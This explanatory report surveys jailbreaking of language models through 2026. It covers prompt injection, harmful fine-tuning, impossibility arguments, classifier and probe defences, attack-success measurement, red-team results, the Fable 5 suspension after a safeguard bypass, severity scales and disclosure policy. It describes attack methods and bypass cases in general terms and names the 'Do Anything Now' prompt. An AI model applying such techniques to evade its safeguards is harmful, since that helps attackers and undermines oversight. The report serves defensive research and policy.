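Both attacks are possible because a model receives its instructions and everything else as one sequence of tokens. Programmers can make a database treat a customer's entry strictly as data, but a language model has no such boundary between instructions and data. Training it to give some text priority makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. David C therefore advises limiting what a successful attack could do, for example by not giving powerful tools to a model that reads strangers' emails.

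Retraining an open-weight model changes the model itself, so the retrained copy answers plainly worded harmful requests from then on, whereas a jailbreak affects only one conversation. Qi and colleagues found that six training steps on a set of 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens, which helps explain why so little training was enough. Earlier studies they cite found that training on harmless examples can also weaken safety, so a company that adapts a model for its own use may make it less safe by accident.

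### Is the weakness inherent?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that it is, for any model in which training has made bad behaviour unlikely without removing it. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α, the weight of the bad part, very small. But a prompt changes the weights, because text that the bad part would be more likely to produce is evidence for that part. If each sentence of a prompt is k times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, then after n sentences

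odds of the bad part = kⁿ × α / (1 − α)

With k = 3 and α at one in a million, a prompt of 13 sentences makes the bad part more likely than not. If better training cuts α a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs 19 sentences, only six more. Training would rule the behaviour out only if it reduced α to zero.

The proof assumes that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt gets, so that each new sentence keeps adding evidence. A model might instead learn to treat a run of suspicious sentences as a reason to refuse, and then k would not stay at 3. Wolf and colleagues found some support for their assumptions in Meta's early LLaMA models, but that is weak evidence about models with newer kinds of safety training. The theorem also covers only the model itself, not any classifiers or account bans used with it.

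Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) extend the argument to some of those safeguards in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They put filters around a range of models and gave the filters increasing amounts of computation. Harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero. However, they identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining output may have been harmless text that contained those keywords. They also describe a result by Ball and colleagues (2025), who used cryptography to construct harmful requests that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, although a more powerful model can. This result proves that a perfect filter is impossible, but it doesn't show that an ordinary criminal could write such requests.

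*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different reason to expect the weakness to last. Its formal analysis finds that the parts of a model that let a changed prompt escape refusal also support useful answers, so removing the weakness completely would conflict with keeping the model useful. Wei and colleagues claimed more narrowly that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing training methods. They argued that making models larger would not help by itself, and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

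The best reply to the impossibility argument is that knowing a harmful output is possible tells us very little about the risk. A language model gives almost any text some probability above zero, so in principle it could answer a question about yoga with instructions for a weapon. Nobody plans for that because it would take far too many attempts. People rely on passwords for the same reason, even though a thief could guess them. The useful measure for a jailbreak is how much time, skill and money an attacker needs to get worthwhile help.

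Developers can raise this cost without making the model itself any harder to jailbreak. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt gets the account banned with probability b. The chance of success before a ban is

p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If p, the probability that the model gives way on a given attempt, is one in 1,000 and nobody bans accounts, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, after 1,000 attempts on average. If p stays the same but each attempt has a probability b of one in 50 of getting the account banned, the chance of success falls to about 5% per account, and the attacker needs about 21 accounts on average.

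It is hard to make jailbreaking difficult enough to deter misuse. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, other people can copy it with very little effort. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home also faces no risk of being banned. How difficult jailbreaking needs to be depends on the harm. A safeguard that takes a skilled person a week to defeat will deter most fraudsters, who have easier options, but a group that wants to start an epidemic might need to succeed only once.

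## Which defences against jailbreaks work, and how well do they hold?

Skilled testers can still jailbreak well-defended models, but some developers have made this much harder, mostly by adding defences around the model that an attack has to get past all at once. Specialists need hours to jailbreak the best-defended models, while techniques that anyone can find online work on others within minutes.

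### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training is the oldest defence. Developers can strengthen it by adding jailbreak attempts to the training examples, or by teaching the model to stop partway through a harmful answer. But a model with no other defence can look much safer than it is.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of the nonprofit FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request. Each of three jailbreaks made it comply with 98% to 100% of requests in every domain, and it kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. The jailbreaks took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours of work. The quickest was already public and had worked on an earlier DeepSeek model.

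MLCommons, an industry body that produces AI benchmarks, graded 39 systems, and 35 got a lower grade for resisting jailbreaks than for safety on direct requests.

A newer kind of training, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A model that knows a rule can apply it to a request in an unfamiliar form, rather than having to guess from examples of refusals. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), also at FAR.AI, write in *AI Security Leaderboard* that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, because the model has more opportunity to notice a trick. OpenAI uses this training together with other safeguards, so tests of its finished products can't show how much the training contributes.

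### Classifiers around the model

When classifiers guard a model, an attacker has to persuade the model to answer and also get both the request and the answer past a separate system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a system. The developers write a "constitution", a list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemistry, it might allow explanations of school-level reactions but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of each kind, software translates, rephrases and disguises them, and the developers train the classifiers on the results. One classifier reads the request, and another scores the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

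Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of its jailbreak defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software. The early version also refused many harmless requests.

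Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version that covered chemical weapons. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. This is good evidence that the classifiers accounted for most of the refusals. The practical version also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more compute to run. But it was tested only with automated attacks, and the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the stricter version.

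Anthropic has since made the classifiers much cheaper. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save computing power, they put a probe in front of it. A probe is a simple formula applied to activations that the model has already computed:

score = σ(w · v + b)

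In this formula, v is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. In one example, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation per token than even a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the system then combines their scores. This works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

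Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if one attack produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
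| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last design is clearly cheaper, adding less than 1% to the cost of running a model, compared with about a quarter for the first design if it matched the 2025 classifiers. The evidence that the last design is also more secure is weaker, because it rests on one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would reveal 3.7 such weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

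The paid programme took more than 1,700 hours, and nobody in it found a universal jailbreak for the last design. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Companies that run their own services can also use a classifier that reads a written policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and outputs its reasons with each verdict. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that a team can change the policy without retraining the model. The approach suits new kinds of harm, for which there are few training examples, but it works best when speed matters less.

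### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Take a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If a classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, it produces

true alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

Only about 2% of the alarms are true. Catching the last harmful request would add one true alarm. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more, because about 500 false alarms would remain and one alarm in six would be true.

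A single alarm is therefore poor evidence of bad intent. If each request came from a different person, banning everyone flagged in the original example would punish about 50 honest users for each dangerous one. Adding a second check that was as accurate as the original classifier and made unrelated mistakes would leave 98 true alarms and 25 false ones. In practice, both checks may misread the same requests, such as a toxicologist's question about a poison, which would leave more false alarms.

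False alarms also affect some users more than others. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the false alarms are among them, a system that wrongly blocks 0.05% of all requests blocks 5% of those about biology, which a working biologist would notice every day.

### The safety margin

A classifier scores each request, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold chosen by the developer. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low to create a safety margin, so that the system also blocks harmful requests that the classifier has slightly underrated, including those disguised by a jailbreak.

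For example, let the scores of harmless requests form a bell curve around 0 and those of harmful requests a bell curve around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A jailbreak lowers the score of a harmful request by 1. Two possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Plain harmful requests blocked | Jailbroken requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.5% | 92% | 66% |
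| 1.67, with a safety margin | 4.7% | 99% | 91% |

The margin cuts the share of jailbroken requests that get through from 34% to 9%, but it blocks more than nine times as many harmless requests.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreaks of that model reported by the end of June reached only into the margin or slightly beyond, where requests were unlikely to do much harm. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without helping an attacker much.

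At launch, Fable 5's classifier had such a large safety margin that it blocked almost all biology requests, including those from honest users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version switched users to a weaker model about 85% less often for biology requests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch, so professional drug developers couldn't rely on Fable 5.

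Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. If harmful requests in the bell-curve example scored 5 on average instead of 4, the higher threshold would block 99% of the plain ones and 92% of the jailbroken ones, while still blocking only 0.5% of harmless requests.

### Monitoring and patching

Other checks run after the user has received the answer. Anthropic's safeguards plan combines real-time classifiers with more powerful offline ones that look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Offline classifiers can be slower and use more compute because no user is waiting for them. Monitoring can't take back a harmful answer, but the developer can use it to ban an account or fix a weakness before others exploit it.

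When researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A patch for one technique may not stop variations on it, so Timm and colleagues recommend turning each newly discovered technique into a general template and testing many versions of it.

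The layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. If three layers missed 10%, 5% and 20% of attacks, and their failures were independent, only

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. Attackers look for prompts that defeat every layer, so the true share is probably higher. Combining dissimilar checks, such as a probe on the model's activations and a classifier that reads text, makes such prompts harder to find.

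### Judging whether a jailbreak worked

Attack success rate is the usual measure of resistance:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful / all attempts

Tests usually produce too many answers for people to read, so another model judges them. If the grading is loose, that model may count an answer as a successful jailbreak when it begins helpfully but contains nothing useful. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave their judge model a list of details that a harmful answer would contain, and compared how many appeared with how many were in an unguarded model's answer.

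The measured rate of harmful answers can vary widely with the choice of judge. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, had five models from different companies judge the same 6,840 answers. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20.0% harmful. Franco counted a jailbreak only when at least four of the five judges agreed.

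Timm and colleagues compared their automated judges with people on 600 answers, and the two agreed on 89%. The automated judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. False successes can matter more than missed ones when a model is well defended. If ten of 10,000 attempts succeeded, judges with these error rates would count about eight of them, plus about 230 failures. The measured success rate would be 2.4%, when the true rate was 0.1%.

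A jailbroken model's detailed answer may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found that two kinds of jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who used them would have got worse help than the success rate suggested. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, and the jailbroken DeepSeek model lost very little accuracy.

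### One answer or a universal jailbreak?

Getting a single forbidden answer is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe. Davies leads the UK AI Security Institute team that tests safeguards by attacking them. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong.

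Suppose an attacker needs ten answers. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success, getting all ten will take about 714 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time, it will take about 13. The extra attempts give the developer far more opportunities to notice the attacker.

The figure of 1.4% comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how models do on the company's safety tests. It is the chance that one jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

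1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 1.4% chance of success, independent of the others, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests and techniques are much more likely to work than others. The same average of 1.4% could mean that one request in ten has a 14% chance per attempt and the rest have none. After 50 attempts, the chance of success on a randomly chosen request would then be only about 10%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could raise that figure, though a ban would cut the attempts short.

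The evidence suggests that a few weak spots account for many successful jailbreaks. In Franco's tests, automated attacks that succeeded usually did so within one or two rounds of revision, and further rounds added little. People also differ in skill. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each. If everyone had sent that many and every message had the same chance, nearly all participants would have succeeded. Only 1,179 did, though some of the others probably sent very few messages.

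### How long the UK institute needs

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards by having specialists attack them, with the developers' cooperation. In December 2025 it reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The time needed to jailbreak some models had risen sharply. Experts took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system for biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another released six months later. They could use a publicly known weakness on the first system but had to develop a new attack for the second. The institute attributes the increase mainly to the effort companies put into extra layers of protection, and found only a weak link between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks.

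Two systems can't establish a trend for the whole industry, and the institute found large differences between models and between types of request. Davies cites one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Some recent models from other companies took only about 30 minutes even for biology. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to attack than closed ones. Time to jailbreak is also a rough measure, since it depends on who is doing the work and what they already know.

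The institute's newer results show that a specialist team can still break defences that hold for hours. In February 2026 it reported the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which human attackers had earlier broken only once in about 3,700 hours of attempts. Automation could save attackers much of that labour, but making many attempts also gives the developer more to detect.

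A few months later, the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in OpenAI's set. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. A configuration problem prevented the institute from confirming how well the final version worked.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, published in July 2026, contains a similar result. According to a summary by the security vendor Penligent, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access (partial inside information about the system), so an ordinary user would probably need longer.

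### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

To compare companies, Timm and colleagues estimated how much an attacker would have to spend. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and had a program combine them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The targets were the main models of four companies in July 2026.

The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds. A jailbreak first had to work on half of eight requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. In the last round it had to work on at least 75% of all 72 to count as universal in that domain. The results were:

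| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Because all four models faced the same attacks, the contrast is strong evidence that safeguards differ between companies. A jailbreak had to work on 75% of requests to count, so occasional errors by the judges are unlikely to have produced the gap. Results also differed greatly between domains. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for cybersecurity alone cost only $24 to find. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where its predecessor had ten, but in every other domain it had about as many as its predecessor or more.

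The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because the researchers found no successful jailbreaks and so could not calculate an average. Finding none among 1,000 random combinations suggests, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than three in 1,000 would work, but some still might. The estimates also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and searches at random, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

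Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which take more resources but often work better against strong defences. This helps explain why none of FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-July, even though the UK institute had just broken that model family's safeguards in every round of testing. FAR.AI tested combinations of known techniques, while the institute's specialists could study the system and develop new ones.

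### Success rates late in 2026

Gray Swan tests models with jailbreaks that take one or several turns. These were its newest published success rates per attempt in early December 2026:

| Model | Help with chemical weapons | Help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan's success rates per attempt can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's figures. A model with a low rate could still have one universal jailbreak that Gray Swan's tests didn't include, and a model with a higher rate could be giving only isolated answers that would not take an attacker through a whole process. In Gray Swan's November competition, success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An earlier competition, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, had 62,000 successes in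 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The tasks and models were different, so the lower overall rate in 2026 is not evidence of progress.

In Franco's study, success rates varied with the type of attack. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, misinformation and cybersecurity. Fixed disguises, which don't adapt to the model's responses, succeeded in at most 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against each of two Claude models. Attacks in which another model revised or reframed the request succeeded more often. Across the two kinds that Franco ran in full on all three models, the success rate was 2.7% for Claude Fable 5, 5.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference.

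Fable 5 gave 620 confirmed harmful answers in Franco's tests, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because Franco counted single answers and allowed a new prompt for every request. Many of the requests also fell outside the areas Anthropic's strictest classifiers cover. A model can be strongly protected against helping with biological weapons and still be fairly easy to jailbreak for misinformation.

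Public tests cover only a small part of what a patient expert could try. Competitions last weeks and paid tests run for a limited number of hours, but a well-funded group could spend months on one model and keep its method secret. Testers usually report the weaknesses they find, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how companies then try to fix them. Test results can therefore go out of date as developers patch old weaknesses and attackers find new ones. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

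## What should happen when a jailbreak is found?

Testers keep finding jailbreaks even in well-defended models, so developers and governments need a way to decide how serious each one is and what to do about it. In June 2026 the US government responded to a jailbreak with an order that took Anthropic's newest models offline worldwide.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The White House had issued an executive order on AI security a week earlier. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test.

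Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Within three days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards. With their prompts, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the government.

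At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department under export-control law. It barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

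Anthropic then worked with the government and Amazon to review the report, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

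The two sides still disagree about what happened:

| Question | Government officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How far did the bypass reach? | Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5 | It allowed only routine defensive work |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It brushed off the first warnings | It received no details at first and never refused to fix anything |
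| Was its chief executive available? | Anthropic said that Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

Each of these answers relies on one side's account, and many come from people Fox Business does not name. In its report, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the controls. A source close to the company said the first call contained only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

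The officials had some reason to be alarmed. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so a bypass that gave the public those abilities would have been dangerous. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

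Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. By the end of June, Anthropic had tested more models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

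This comparison is the best evidence that the demonstration itself gave little uplift. It doesn't settle the officials' claim that the same technique would have worked on harder targets that only Mythos 5 could attack. Anthropic's first statement also mentioned only finding flaws, while its later account included the exploit code. The company's published rules class writing exploits as high-risk work that Fable 5's classifiers should block, so the safeguards failed at something they were meant to do, even if weaker models could have written the same code.

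Independent evidence is scarce. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* mentions that the security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed parts of the Amazon report, and cites her alongside Anthropic's description of it as routine defensive work. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in July, but the new classifier was already in place, so its result is little evidence about the version Amazon tested.

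The order also followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the administration. Kahn reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former adviser in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. The earlier conflict makes an attack on Anthropic plausible but doesn't prove it, since the government also asked OpenAI to delay a model later that month.

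### The draft severity scale

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to measure how severe the bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to provide such a measure. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the scale as a tool to help companies and governments discuss jailbreak risks.

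The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were four, one critical jailbreak would be as serious as 64 low ones, so a count of jailbreaks would be a poor guide to a model's safety.

A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
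|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
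| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain is how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's skill in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that only an expert prompter can use might still help that person a great deal. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the few correct answers.

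The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is. For example, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days, as a universal jailbreak because users could add it to almost any request. The prompt was also public and easy to copy. It would still be CJS-0 if the ChatGPT of that time could not help an attacker more than existing tools did.

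Graders can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick way to block the technique.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used logging software, to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity can change over time. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell today gives attackers no new capability, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

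This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response, but it also serves Anthropic's interests. If the company's tests of weaker models are right, the bypass Amazon reported would probably be rated CJS-0, and the incident that took Anthropic's best model offline would officially count as harmless. Amazon is helping to write the scale, which gives some protection against a self-serving standard.

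The scale also has the same problem as other measures of uplift against rival models. If one technique jailbreaks two equally capable models, each company could cite the other's model to score its own jailbreak at zero. Graders could avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model only with what attackers could do without the technique.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria correspond closely to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The clearest difference is who proposed the system. A body that represents several competing developers is better placed than one company to get developers to use a common scale.

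That doesn't make the scale independent. Resilient Cyber argues that any scale run by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble winning trust, and would prefer one run by a group such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general. (A founding member of that project wrote the Resilient Cyber article.) The security group 0DIN had also proposed a numerical scheme, described in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, that scores techniques across models, topics and scenarios. Counting models is useful because a technique that works on four companies' products needs four fixes, but the breadth axis in Anthropic's draft counts only targets and types of attack.

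### Comparison with software flaws

Both proposals borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Software makers, security teams and regulators have used it for nearly two decades as a common way to describe how bad a flaw is. Its base score describes the flaw itself and doesn't fall when attackers get better tools, whereas a jailbreak's level on Anthropic's scale can drop to zero.

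The history of CVSS also shows the risk of relying on one number. Resilient Cyber cites research in which fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity reduced risk no more than fixing them at random. A severe flaw may be on a machine that nobody can reach, while attackers use a milder one every day. Security teams therefore combine CVSS with other information, such as the estimated chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The US government no longer uses CVSS scores to set its agencies' deadlines for fixing flaws.

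Anthropic's draft covers some of this through discoverability and ease of weaponisation, but it leaves out where the model is used. The same jailbreak could make a shop's chatbot write something offensive or make an agent that controls a company's servers delete the company's data. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations not to adjust scores to their own circumstances, because most never did so for CVSS.

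A jailbreak is also harder to patch than a software flaw. Correcting particular lines of code usually closes a software flaw, but a jailbreak is a way of wording a request, which an attacker can change. For example, Anthropic's new classifier reliably blocked the technique in the Amazon report, but not necessarily every variation on it. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt, though like the earlier impossibility results, it rules out only a perfect fix.

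Patching a jailbreak can also make a model less useful to honest users, as when the new classifier flagged more harmless requests, whereas most software patches remove nothing that people want. But companies that host their own models can deliver a fix to everyone at once, while a software flaw stays open on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

### Reporting and publishing jailbreaks

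A developer can only fix a jailbreak it knows about. Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI companies offer nothing as dependable for jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to companies, so they have direct experience of the current terms for researchers and a stake in improving them.

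They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models may report it to both.

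Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other developers and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But it pays nothing and covers only one kind of misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of the June suspension, since the company's rules on weapons, a graver danger, remain strict.

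Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Those buttons let a user flag a bad answer but not explain a method that produces hundreds of them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

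Companies may have reasons to avoid such reports. A written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it later. A company that rates the severity of jailbreaks in its own models also looks better if it calls them minor. Researchers face legal risks too, because trying to get harmful answers breaks most usage policies, and the protections that companies promise to people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

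Some researchers post the jailbreaks they find on social media. Publishing can force a slow company to act, warn other developers whose models have the same weakness, and let customers and lawmakers see how well safeguards work. It also earns the finder credit, which matters to people who are not paid.

The case against publishing is stronger for jailbreaks than for most software flaws. Exploiting a software flaw often takes skill, but anyone can paste a prompt. A variation of the prompt may work on other companies' models, and open-weight models will stay vulnerable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks.

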